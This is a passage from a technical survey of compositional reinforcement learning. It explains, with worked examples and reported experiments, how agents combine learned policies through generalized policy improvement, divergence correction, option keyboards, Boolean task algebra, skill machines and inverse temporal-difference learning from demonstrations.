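|---|---|---|---|
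| L or R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| N | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

GPI takes L or R and earns 0.5. Averaging takes M and earns 0.45. Neither takes N, which leads to 0.8.

The continuous-control experiments used the same idea with a sliding point, a five-joint arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". Two targets each gave reward in one task, and a third gave partial reward in both, which made it the best target for an equal mixture. With the point, GPI and averaging both failed to reach the third target. With the arm, both mostly went to one of the other two targets. With the ball and the ant, GPI largely succeeded and averaging failed.

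Hunt and colleagues used a soft version of GPI, for which they proved a matching guarantee, and report that its performance depended noticeably on the temperature. The original two-step example shows how this can happen. At a temperature of 0.02, the soft-optimal policy for task A takes m less than 1% of the time, so M is worth about 0.45 on the mixture and GPI rejects it. At 0.1, the policy takes m 27% of the time, so M is worth about 0.54 even without the entropy bonus, and GPI chooses it. Randomness in the stored policies can therefore reveal compromises that depend on actions a deterministic policy would never take.

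### Correcting the average

Hunt and colleagues also showed that the error in the average has an exact formula. For soft-optimal policies, the optimal value for the mixture is

Q⋆_b(s, a) = b Q_A(s, a) + (1 − b) Q_B(s, a) − C_b(s, a)

where the correction C_b satisfies

C_b(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ π_A(a′|s′)^b π_B(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/α)], with the sum over all actions a′

The sum measures how much the two policies overlap in the next state s′. If the policies are identical there and no later correction is needed, the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The less they overlap, the larger the correction. The exponential gives less weight to actions that lead to later disagreement between the policies, so that disagreement also affects the correction at earlier states. Hunt and colleagues call the method divergence correction.

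In the original two-step world with a temperature of 0.05, each policy takes its favourite action at the second junction 88% of the time and m 12% of the time. The sum is about 0.119, almost all of it from m, so the correction for M is −0.05 × log 0.119, or about 0.106. This lowers the averaged soft value of M from 0.906 to 0.800. If m instead has features of (0.1, 0.1), the policies almost never choose the same action. The sum falls to 0.00025, the correction rises to 0.415, and the corrected value of M is 0.485. The agent therefore correctly takes M in the first case and L or R in the second.

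In the experiments, divergence correction found the best policy for all three pairs of grid tasks and reached the compromise target with all four bodies. On another ant task with two incompatible goals, it did as well as GPI and much better than averaging.

The correction depends on b, so an agent that must handle any mixture of two tasks has to learn it for every b. Hunt and colleagues trained one network for each pair of tasks, with b as an input. Ten tasks would need 45 networks, which would still cover only mixtures of two tasks. The formula extends to more tasks, but the correction then depends on several weights and becomes harder to learn. Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical for combining many policies. GPI also accepts negative weights, while the correction formula requires nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

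A simpler version learns the correction only for b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other mixtures. This scaling is exact only under assumptions that Hunt and colleagues say are unjustified, such as that both policies have bell-shaped action distributions with the same variance. It still performed almost as well as the full correction except with the sliding point, where it did well once the experimenters used GPI's value as a minimum.

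If the agent has to train for every b anyway, it could instead learn the action values for every mixture. Hunt and colleagues also tested this, and it worked with the point but did not produce a good policy for the ant. It also requires the agent to observe both tasks' rewards while it trains, whereas divergence correction needs only the learned policies and recorded transitions. Even with divergence correction, though, the agent must train for every mixture before the request arrives.

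### Exact relations and bounds for other combinations

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends the correction from weighted sums to any bounded function f of the rewards, including the minimum. The further task whose solution corrects the transformed action values has the reward

κ = f(rewards) + γV_f(s′) − f(action values)

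where V_f(s′) is the value of the next state according to the transformed action values. The first two terms are what the action should be worth if the transformed values are right about the next state, so κ is the amount by which they contradict themselves. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) carries the relation over to ordinary reinforcement learning, without an entropy bonus.

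In the original two-step example, M has an averaged value of 0.9. It gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose best averaged value is 0.8, so κ is 0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Adding this to 0.9 gives the correct value of 0.8. The whole error appears after one step here, but in a larger world errors accumulate over many steps, and the agent has to solve the task with reward κ to add them up.

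Bounds can sometimes make learning unnecessary. For mixtures with positive weights, the true value lies between GPI's value and the weighted sum of optimal values, provided the stored values are exact. In the original example, M is therefore worth between 0.45 and 0.9, while L and R are worth exactly 0.5. The agent cannot tell from its stored knowledge which is better, because the range for M includes 0.5. If the upper limit for M were below 0.5, the agent could reject M without learning anything.

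*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* derives upper and lower bounds on the optimal value for a broad class of task combinations. One bound comes directly from the old tasks' values, while the other requires solving another task. The paper also proves that a policy based on the transformed old values is close to optimal when the bounds are close together. An agent training on the new task can clip its value estimates to these bounds, and the paper reports that this speeds up learning.

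Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, put GPI and averaging in one framework for robot control. They likewise classify GPI's estimate as too low and value averaging's as too high. However, one of the rules they say overestimates averages the stored policies' values on the new task. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so this estimate is at most GPI's. In the two-step example, it gives M a value of 0.45, not 0.9. To overestimate, the rule has to combine the best return on A under one policy with the best return on B under another.

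### Which policies to store

All these methods take the stored policies as given. An agent that can choose what to learn in advance could store a policy that makes the compromise. How many policies would it need to be ready for every mixture?

A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every list of task weights. The weights are usually nonnegative and add up to 1. A policy belongs in the set if it has the highest value for at least one list of weights.

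In the original two-step example, the set has three policies. One takes L, one takes R, and one takes M followed by m. M followed by l has features of (0.9, 0), so it is never best when the weights are non-negative, because L gives (1, 0), but it is best for some negative weights. If the agent should collect as little of both features as possible, M followed by l or r would collect a total of 0.9, while every other route would collect at least 1.

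An agent can build the set without trying every mixture. For example, it might start with the policies for tasks A and B. It then looks for corner weights, where the best stored policy changes from one to another. These two policies tie at (0.5, 0.5), where each is worth 0.5. Solving that mixture produces the middle route, which is worth 0.8. The new ties are at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The agent solves both mixtures, finds nothing better than 0.8, and stops. It can stop there because the largest possible improvement always occurs at a corner weight, so a set that contains an optimal policy for every corner weight contains one for every mixture.

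Each step requires solving a full reinforcement-learning task, and Alegre and colleagues note that the number of policies in the set often grows exponentially with the number of reward features. A complete set is therefore realistic only when there are few features.

### Changing the weights from state to state

The option keyboard makes more use of a small library. In reinforcement learning, an option is a behaviour that comes with a rule for when to stop. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) compares each learned option to a piano key and each weighted combination to a chord. A higher-level learner, called the player, picks a list of weights. GPI then chooses actions for those weights until the option ends, and the player picks new weights. Ending the option is an extra action with its own reward, so GPI selects it in the same way as any other action.

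Later work lets the weights change at every step. If ω(s) is the list of weights for state s, the agent follows

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of max over i of ψ^{πᵢ}(s, a) · ω(s)

Ordinary GPI is the special case in which ω(s) always equals the task weights.

This is enough to solve the two-step example with only the policies for tasks A and B. Alegre and colleagues use weights that can be negative and whose squares add up to 1. With weights of (−0.71, −0.71) at the first junction, L and R are worth −0.71 each. M is worth about −0.64 (−0.71 × 0.9), because either stored policy would collect only 0.9 after it. M has the highest value, so the agent takes it. At the second junction, the weights change to (0.71, 0.71), so m is worth 1.14 and l and r are worth 0.64 each. The agent takes m and earns 0.8 on the real task.

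The negative weights are used here only to make GPI choose M. Taken literally, they would reward the agent for collecting as little as possible, which nobody wants. No positive weights would make GPI choose M, because both stored policies earn less after M than they could have earned immediately. The keyboard's weights are therefore controls, and the agent has to learn how to use them from the reward for the actual task. This is often easier than learning individual actions, since the same weights can be useful for many steps in a row.

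Barreto and colleagues argue that combining rewards preserves the purpose of a skill, while combining behaviours directly may not. For example, an agent might know two ways to grasp an object, but a mixture of the two movements could fail to grasp it. They also expect both approaches to have advantages and disadvantages.

The first experiment in "The Option Keyboard" used a grid world in which an agent had to keep two nutrients within set limits by collecting three types of food. Both nutrients fell at every step, so the most useful food kept changing. The agent learned one option for each nutrient and could then choose among eight combinations that sought, avoided or ignored each nutrient. It was compared with a learner that had only the two original options and with one that had no options. Which of these two did better depended on the nutrient limits, but the keyboard did well in both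 versions of the world. With m nutrients, learning a separate option for every combination would require about 3^m options.

In the second experiment, the simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions had to reach a target that moved each time the robot got there. The keyboard players learned much better policies than a player limited to the three original directions. A larger choice of directions slowed learning but improved the final result. When the experimenters replaced GPI inside the keyboard with value averaging, with or without an entropy bonus, the results were worse.

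### Finding a small library that is sufficient

The keyboard still depends on which policies are in the library. Earlier keyboards mostly used options that researchers designed by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaces these with options that the agent discovers from its predictions of which states follow which. This removes the need for hand design but does not guarantee that the keyboard can solve every mixture optimally.

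Alegre and colleagues provide such a guarantee with a method called Option Keyboard Basis. It trains a function ω(s, w) that chooses the keyboard's weights from the current state s and the task weights w, and adds policies to the library only when they are needed:

1. Learn an optimal policy for one task, such as an equal mixture of all the features, and store it.
2. Train ω on the corner weights, adding new corners as they appear, until there are no new ones.
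3. At each corner, check whether the keyboard can act optimally. If some action would still earn more than the keyboard's choice after training has converged, the stored policies cannot express the best behaviour.
4. If the check fails anywhere, learn an optimal policy for one of the failed tasks, store it, remove any stored policy that is no longer needed, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

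In the original two-step example, the method needs only one policy. It starts with the equal mixture and stores the policy that takes M and then m. At the first junction, this policy's successor features are (1, 0) for L, (0, 1) for R and (0.8, 0.8) for M. With these values, even ordinary GPI chooses the best first action for every mixture. This policy can therefore replace the three in the convex coverage set, while the two policies for tasks A and B can do so only with a keyboard. The example is unusually favourable because L and R end the episode, so no stored behaviour is needed after them.

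Alegre and colleagues prove that the library never needs more policies than the smallest convex coverage set, and that the keyboard is optimal for every mixture with non-negative weights. The proof assumes that the agent learns each stored policy perfectly and that training ω finds the best choice of weights whenever one exists. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with neural networks. The library may also have to be as large as the full coverage set. This happens, for example, when each mixture requires the agent to go down a different corridor, because no policy can then substitute for another.

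The keyboard can tolerate some errors in the successor features that would make GPI choose the wrong action. It learns its weights from the reward it receives, so it can compensate for these errors as long as some choice of weights ranks the best action first.

The experiments compared the keyboard with SFOLS, which builds a convex coverage set and combines its policies with GPI. Each method had the same number of interactions with the environment per iteration, and the keyboard had to use half of its interactions to train ω. The results are averages over 15 runs. In Minecart, a standard problem with three reward features, the keyboard came close to optimal performance with only two or three stored policies. It also beat SFOLS in a motorway-driving simulation with three features.

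Alegre and colleagues tested the keyboard on a robot-arm task with two, four, six and eight features. The arm had to pick up a block and move it, and each feature was the block's distance from a different target. The keyboard's lead over SFOLS increased with the number of features. Choosing new tasks at random, instead of from the corners where the keyboard had failed, made less difference as the number grew. With more features the keyboard has more controls, so a less careful choice of policies may be enough.

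For all these weighted mixtures, the agent trains ω in advance and can act on a new request without further learning. Rewards that are not weighted sums need a new ω. In one test, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect every item of one type before any item of another. Although this task is a sequence, the state includes the remaining items and so already records the agent's progress. The agent solved the task by keeping its stored policies and training a new ω. An earlier method that stores one policy per feature also solved it, but learned more slowly. DQN, which had to learn individual actions from scratch, failed.

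Alegre and colleagues prove that the keyboard can represent the best policy for a non-linear reward if, in every state, that policy takes the same action as some policy in the convex coverage set. Some rewards do not meet this condition. Suppose the second junction had a fourth action with features (0.6, 0.6), and the agent received a non-linear reward only for those exact totals. For any weights, l, r or m would have a higher weighted sum than the new action, so the keyboard could never select it, whichever policies the agent had stored.

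## Combining tasks with and, or and not

No weighted mixture of two tasks can express "both" or "either". For example, in a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each, task T could reward reaching either of the top two goals, and task L could reward reaching either of the left two. A weighted sum of the tasks gives a reward of w_T at the top-right goal, w_L at the bottom-left goal and w_T + w_L at the top-left goal. "T and L" should give a reward only at the top-left goal, so w_T and w_L would both have to be zero, but then the top-left goal gives no reward either. "T or L" should give the same reward at all three goals, which also requires both weights to be zero.

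Suppose that each step gives a reward of −0.1, a desired goal gives 2 and any other goal gives −0.1. The average of the two tasks then gives 2 at the top-left goal and 0.95 at the top-right and bottom-left goals. If the top-right goal is at least 11 steps closer than the top-left one, the agent goes to the top right, which is wrong when the goal must satisfy both tasks. If the top-right goal is one to ten steps closer, the agent makes the longer trip to the top left, which is unnecessary when satisfying either task is enough.

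Applying the logical operations to rewards gives the intended results. The larger of the two rewards ("or") is 2 at three of the goals, and the smaller ("and") is 2 only at the top left. Negation reflects L's rewards, swapping high and low, so "not L" gives 2 at the right-hand goals and −0.1 at the left-hand ones. To act on these rewards without further training, the agent also needs to combine the values it has learned.

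### Exact results for "or"

The first exact results came from control theory. In 2009, Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, studied problems with the same dynamics and running costs but different final costs. The controller can choose any probabilities for the next state, but pays more the further they depart from how the system would move if left alone. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x, and q(x) the running cost there. The "desirability" z(x) = exp(−v(x)) then satisfies

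z(x) = exp(−q(x)) E[z(x′)]

where x′ is the next state of the uncontrolled system. Unlike Bellman's equation, this has no maximum in it, so a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution. If the new problem's desirability is a weighted sum of the old ones at the final states, it is the same weighted sum everywhere.

The best controller for the new problem is a mixture of the old controllers. The share of controller k in state x is w_k z_k(x), divided by the sum of these terms over all the controllers. Policies combine by a simple rule here, although the shares depend on the value functions. Todorov mixed controllers that moved a simulated arm to two widely separated targets. The mixed controller moved the arm to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something knocked the arm off course.

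Nine years later, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried this over to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. They assumed deterministic dynamics and tasks that differ only in their rewards at goals, where the episode ends. The optimal values for a soft version of "or" are then

Q(s, a) = τ log Σ w_k exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ), with the sum over the learned tasks k

where τ is the temperature and the weights add up to 1. As τ approaches zero, the weights stop mattering and the formula becomes the largest of the Q_k. The agent can therefore solve "A or B" in ordinary reinforcement learning by taking the larger of two optimal action values. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) also takes a maximum, but in general it guarantees only an improvement on the stored policies. Here the result is optimal. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions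 in Reinforcement Learning*, the later conference version, demonstrated the method in a video game.

The maximum works for "or" because an episode ends at a single goal. The best goal for "A or B" is either the best goal for A or the best goal for B, and the agent has already learned the value of both. The best goal for "A and B" may be neither, so *Will it Blend?* offered only the averaging approximation.

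### Values that cover every goal

Nangue Tasse and colleagues solved this problem in 2020 with their Boolean task algebra. A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not", for example that "A and not A" is always false. Like van Niekerk's method, theirs assumes that all tasks share states, actions and deterministic dynamics, that there is no discounting, and that the tasks differ only in their rewards at a shared set of goals.

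The agent learns an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which has the goal g as an extra input. It gives the value of taking action a in state s when the agent is trying to end the episode at g. Ending at any other goal brings a penalty so large that no shortcut is worth it. The best policy for g therefore always reaches g if it can, even in a task that gives no reward there. As a result, the extended value has two parts:

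Q̄(s, g, a) = (reward collected on the best path to g after action a) + (the task's reward at g)

The path's reward is the same for every task, so the smaller of two extended values is that reward plus the smaller of the two goal rewards. This is the extended value for "A and B". The same reasoning works for the larger value and for the reflection. The main theorem of the algebra is that the operations that combine the rewards also combine the optimal extended values.

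To act, the agent finds the goal and action with the highest combined value. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to GPI with one policy for each goal.

In the four-room example, suppose the agent is in the bottom-right room. The table shows the value of going to each goal by the shortest path:

| Goal | Steps away | T | L | T and L | T or L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
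| Top left | 13 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Top right | 9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Bottom left | 7 | −0.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Bottom right | 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 |

For "T and L", the agent goes to the top left, with a value of 0.7. For "T or L", it goes to the bottom left, the closest of the three acceptable goals. For "neither", it goes to the bottom right, although neither learned task rewards that goal.

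An ordinary value function keeps only the highest number in each column, 1.1 for T and 1.3 for L. The smaller of these is 1.1, but the true value of "T and L" is 0.7. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the smaller value is an upper bound on the value of the "and" task. Here the two highest numbers come from different goals, neither of which satisfies "T and L".

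The laws of Boolean algebra also require the reward at every goal to be one of only two amounts, here 0 or 2. If task A gave a reward of 1 at some goal, "not A" would also give 1 there, and so would "A and not A", which should give 0 everywhere. The theorem about combining values does not need this restriction.

### Sixteen tasks from two

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on the four-room grid. Their learning algorithm keeps a list of the goals it has found so far and updates the values for all of them after every step. Learning an extended value function took more samples than learning an ordinary one, but only by a constant factor.

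After learning T and L, the agent could solve all 16 tasks that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". K suitable base tasks are enough for 2^(2^K) combinations, compared with 2^K − 1 for "or" alone. One can choose the base tasks by giving each goal a different binary number and using each digit as a task, so the number of base tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. In a version with 40 goals, where there are about a trillion ways to choose which goals to reward, the agent needed seven base tasks, while the earlier "or" method needed 40.

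They also used the video game from van Niekerk's work, in which the agent sees an image of the world and collects objects of two shapes and three colours. The agent learned to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares. Without further training, it could then collect objects that were blue or square, only those that were both, or only those that were one but not the other.

Further experiments in the four-room grid relaxed the assumptions by adding rewards for being near goals, letting the tasks end at different places, and making the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Most of the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it.

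### Reducing the algebra to sets of goals

In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026), Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that even the small set of base tasks is unnecessary. They instead use the universal task, which gives the higher reward at every goal, and the empty task, which gives the lower reward at every goal. For any other task, the extended values for a goal are those of the universal task if that goal gives the higher reward, and those of the empty task if it gives the lower reward.

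The table shows why. The row for the top-right goal contains only two numbers, 1.1 for tasks that include the goal and −1.0 for tasks that don't. Each of the other rows also contains only two numbers, so an agent that knows both numbers for each goal can fill in any column. It can treat "or" as the union of two sets of goals, "and" as their intersection, and "not" as the set of remaining goals, then look up the right number for each goal instead of taking maxima or minima of values.

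The original method learned about log₂ n base tasks for n goals, in addition to the universal and empty tasks. The new method learns only the universal and empty tasks, or any other two tasks that divide the goals between them. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman had already noticed that the other base tasks were redundant in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022), but Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved it and worked out the simpler method.

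Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two methods on grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both gave optimal policies with enough training, but the goal-set method consistently earned more reward when training was shorter. This is likely because the maximum and minimum can mix parts of different value functions while the estimates are still inaccurate. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per value function, but more steps in total because it had more functions to learn. Both methods ended with similar returns. The goal-set method also took less time to combine tasks, and the difference grew with the number of goals.

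Given this result, the Boolean task algebra supports only part of the claim that rewards combine in a way policies do not. For these tasks, minimum, maximum and reflection express "and", "or" and "not" exactly, which supports the premise that simple operations on rewards can express what somebody wants. But the combination works because the agent has learned how to reach each goal and how much reward is lost on the way. In each row of the table, the two possible numbers differ by 2.1, the difference between the two goal rewards. If those rewards are known, a list of the reward lost on each path is enough.

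Combining rewards here therefore amounts to choosing among goal-reaching skills. An agent could behave the same way without inferring a reward function if it had one policy per goal, the total penalty along each path and a list of acceptable goals. If only one goal is acceptable, it doesn't need the penalties. Successor features can represent the same tasks with one feature per goal, because any assignment of rewards to goals is then a weighted sum. The logical operations are a convenient way to calculate the weights, but they require both tasks' rewards to be on the same scale. This is easy to arrange when the rewards are handwritten, but not when they are inferred.

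### When actions have random outcomes

The reduction to goal sets depends on deterministic dynamics. If an action can lead to several goals, the best action for "A or B" may be bad for A alone and for B alone.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a world with n goals and a single decision. There is one action for every non-empty set of goals, and it takes the agent to a random member of that set. An action whose set has k members costs 0.5/k², and a desired goal pays 1. With two goals, the expected returns are:

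| Action | Only A desired | Only B desired | Either desired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to A or B at random | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The random action is the best choice only if both goals are acceptable. Extended values cannot represent this. The random action's value is very low for each goal because the action might lead to the other one. An agent that combines these values therefore takes one of the deterministic actions and earns 0.5.

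With more goals, the best action is the one whose set contains exactly the desired goals. A larger set risks an undesired goal, and a smaller one carries a larger penalty. n goals form 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, so ten goals require 1,023 different actions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that an agent cannot always act optimally by combining the values of a small number of learned policies.

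That conclusion applies to values learned for fixed tasks. Successor features would include the random action's cost and its 50% chance of reaching each goal, so GPI would correctly value the action at 0.875 for "either". GPI succeeds here because the episode ends after one action. If the agent first had to decide whether to enter this world, GPI could undervalue entering unless a stored policy took the random action, just as it undervalued M in the two-step example.

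Randomness reduces performance less when it only makes the agent's movements unreliable. In the room grids, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the probability of a slip from 0 to 0.5 and retrained the value functions for each probability. Both methods stayed close to the best possible return at low slip probabilities. At 0.5, both fell short of it, and the original method fell further short.

The difference was largest for tasks with many negations. With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, the goal-set method's average lead was 0.2 when at most a fifth of the terms were negated and 2.3 when at least four-fifths were, although few tasks were at either extreme. Negation combines three estimated values, so their errors can add up, while a maximum or minimum returns one of its inputs unchanged. In the video game, the two methods performed almost equally well at every slip probability, but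 only one of the five tasks used "not".

### Skill machines for sequences

None of these operations can express "A, then B", because the reward for B depends on what has already happened. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) handles sequences by combining goal-reaching skills with a plan. Each task is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". One example is "deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decorations".

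Software converts the formula into a reward machine, a small diagram of the task's stages. The coffee task has one stage before the agent gets coffee, one after, and one each for success and failure. Events such as reaching the coffee machine or breaking a decoration move the task from one stage to another. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it completes the task.

Ordinary goal-reaching skills are not enough for this, because an agent that has learned the quickest way to the coffee machine may walk through a decoration. Skill machines therefore add a record of broken constraints to the state. "At the coffee machine with all decorations intact" and "at the coffee machine after breaking one" become different goals, and the agent learns to reach both. It can then use the Boolean operations described above to carry out "coffee and not broken".

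For a new request, the agent proceeds in four steps:

1. It converts the formula into a reward machine.
2. It calculates the value of each transition between stages. This is quick because the machine has few stages.
3. At each stage, it selects the most valuable transition as its target and treats transitions with a value of zero as things to avoid.
4. It combines its learned skills to reach the target while avoiding the rest, and repeats this when the stage changes.

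Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues prove that this plan always completes the task if the dynamics are deterministic and every transition is achievable from every state. The second condition rules out worlds where finishing one stage can leave the agent unable to start the next.

The plan may still be inefficient, because the agent optimises each stage separately. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The agent goes to the nearer machine and takes 15 steps in total instead of 9. The paper proves that some combination of the learned skills always gives the best behaviour, but the planner may not find it. The agent can start from the plan and improve it with ordinary Q-learning.

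In an office grid world, the agent first learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps. It then performed near-optimally on four long tasks without further training. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning did not learn this task in 400,000 steps. Skill machines that continued to learn gave the best results wherever the original plan was not optimal.

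In a video game with image inputs, the plans were close to optimal on average but sometimes failed on the tasks with the strictest constraints, because small errors in the skills accumulated. The paper also shows a simulated robot completing sequences of movements, but only as example trajectories.

### Planning with a policy basis

*Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) avoids this short-sightedness with successor features. An exit is a place where something relevant to the task can happen, such as a coffee machine or an office. Each exit has one reward feature, which equals 1 when the agent reaches it, so a policy's successor features are the discounted probabilities of reaching each exit. The agent learns a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the exits.

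The weights for a new task come from planning. Let w_j(u) be the value of reaching exit j during stage u. If this completes the task, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the value of continuing from exit j in the next stage, u′:

w_j(u) = max over a and π of w(u′) · ψ^π(j, a)

The agent repeats this calculation until the weights stop changing. At each stage, it then follows GPI with that stage's weights.

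In the coffee example with a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the nearer machine is worth 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, because the office is still 12 steps away. Reaching the other machine is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. After discounting for the steps from the start to each machine, these values become about 0.21 and 0.39, so the agent correctly chooses the machine that is further away. "A, then B" has become a series of weighted mixtures, one for each stage. The weights describe how useful each coffee machine is for the rest of the task, not how much anybody likes it.

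Kuric and colleagues prove that the result is optimal, even with random dynamics, if the policies in the coverage set are optimal. Planning is fast because it covers only the exits and stages. The method needed 15 policies for a delivery grid with 225 states and 12 for an office grid with 121. In both, it reached optimal performance before the Logical Options Framework, an earlier method that learns one policy for each exit. In the office grid, which had two coffee machines, two mail rooms and two offices, the earlier method sometimes converged on a longer route.

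Another experiment shows why one policy per goal is not enough when outcomes are random. The agent crosses a grid towards two equally good exits while a random wind blows it up or down. The best strategy is to head straight across and choose an exit as late as possible. An agent with one policy for each exit has to choose at the start and then correct for the wind. It averaged a return of −22.7, compared with −19.7 for the agent with a coverage set, which includes a policy that delays the choice.

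The drawback is again that the coverage set can become too large to learn in practice when there are many exits. Kuric and colleagues suggest learning only part of it, with a limited loss in performance, or dividing the environment into smaller regions. Both their method and skill machines need a description of the stages, which somebody has to write or infer from demonstrations.

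## Learning shared reward features from demonstrations and comparisons

The methods so far all start from known rewards, which the agent observes or an experimenter writes down. People often cannot write down what they want, but they can demonstrate it or say which of two results they prefer. An agent that combines tasks learned this way has to infer the reward features and the task weights. To use generalized policy improvement (GPI), it also needs successor features for the demonstrators' policies.

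Filos and colleagues infer all three from recordings of several agents with different goals. Their motivating example is a self-driving car among human drivers with various destinations and driving styles. The car can observe their actions but not their goals. Each recording has a label identifying its driver, so the method can look for one list of task weights that explains all of that driver's actions.

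### Fitting features and weights to the demonstrators' choices

PsiPhi-learning treats each demonstrator as soft-optimal for some unknown task. If demonstrator k has successor features ψₖ and task weights wₖ, then

πₖ(a|s) = exp(ψₖ(s, a) · wₖ) / Σ exp(ψₖ(s, a′) · wₖ), with the sum over all actions a′

The formula has no separate temperature parameter because the length of wₖ already controls how consistently the demonstrator chooses the best action. Doubling every weight makes these choices more consistent without changing the goal.

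Training alternates between two losses. The first is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, −E[log πₖ(a|s)], over demonstrator k's recorded actions. Because the policy must have the form given above, minimising this loss also produces estimates of ψₖ and wₖ. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights favours solutions that use only a few features for each demonstrator. Filos and colleagues found that this penalty made the number of features less critical but had little effect on overall performance.

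The second loss recovers the features themselves:

‖ψₖ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψₖ(s′, a′)‖

where s′ and a′ are the demonstrator's next state and action. Temporal-difference learning, the usual way to learn successor features, takes φ as given and adjusts ψ. Here the cloning loss has already provided an estimate of ψₖ, and φ is the main unknown. The features of a step are whatever remains when the agent subtracts the discounted total expected from the next step onwards from the total expected now. Filos and colleagues therefore call the method inverse temporal-difference learning. It needs no interaction with the environment, and the inferred reward of demonstrator k is φ(s, a) · wₖ.

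With a single demonstrator, the weights are unnecessary, so ψ becomes the action value and φ becomes the reward. Suppose the demonstrator for task A in the two-step example has a temperature of 0.1. At the second junction it takes l 73% of the time and m 27% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 1, so the fitted value of l is 1 higher than that of m, which is ten times the true difference of 0.1. If the overall level of the fitted values is also right, l has a value of 9 and m a value of 8. The average value at the second junction, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action, is then about 8.7. The fitted value of M at the first junction is also about 8.7, so the reward for M is the difference between them, 0, which is correct.

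The choices alone do not determine that general level. Filos and colleagues therefore prove that perfectly minimising both losses recovers each demonstrator's reward up to a scale factor and a potential-shaping term. This term depends on a function of the state and does not change the ranking of policies.

When several demonstrators share reward features, a feature learned from one can be used to describe another's behaviour. Demonstrator B's choices show that B values the second feature. The second loss then trains demonstrator A's successor features to predict how much of that feature A collects, even though A's own reward does not depend on it. GPI needs this prediction to estimate the value of A's policy on B's task.

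However, the recordings provide little evidence for some of these predictions. Demonstrator A takes r at the second junction about once in 11,000 visits, so its recordings contain almost no examples of what happens after r. The network can learn from the cloning loss that r is worth little on task A, but not that r would collect 0.9 of the second feature. To learn the latter, the network has to generalise from B's recordings, or the agent has to try r itself.

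### Using the demonstrators' policies on a new task

The agent next practises a task of its own, whose rewards it can observe. It fits its task weights by regression and uses the same data to improve φ. It also learns successor features for its own policy. To act, it applies GPI to the demonstrators' policies and its own. Because GPI tends to select overestimated values, the agent keeps two estimates of the successor features and uses the one that gives the lower value.

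The agent can use a demonstrator's behaviour that helps with the new task before it has learned a good policy of its own. If none of the demonstrators is useful, the agent eventually relies on its own successor features and learns much like an ordinary Q-learner.

Filos and colleagues extend the bound for GPI to features and successor features that the agent has had to estimate. For a new task with weights w′, the shortfall from the best possible value is at most

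(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min over j of ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w′‖δ_ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ))

The first term is the distance to the nearest demonstrated task, as in the original bound. In the second term, δ_r is the largest error in representing any task's reward with the learned features. It counts twice because the features can misrepresent the rewards of both the new task and the nearest demonstrated one. The third term is the error in the successor features, δ_ψ, multiplied by the norm of the new task's weight vector. The last term is the effect of reward errors on the estimated values, where they accumulate over many steps.

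Errors in the inferred reward loosen this bound considerably. With γ = 0.9, the discount factor in one of the experiments, δ_r has a total coefficient of 20 × (2 + 10) = 240, so an error of 0.01 per step allows a shortfall of 2.4. The proof also assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own task, while the inference method assumes that demonstrators are only soft-optimal, so the guarantee does not quite cover the agents that the method is for.

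### Driving, coins and fruit

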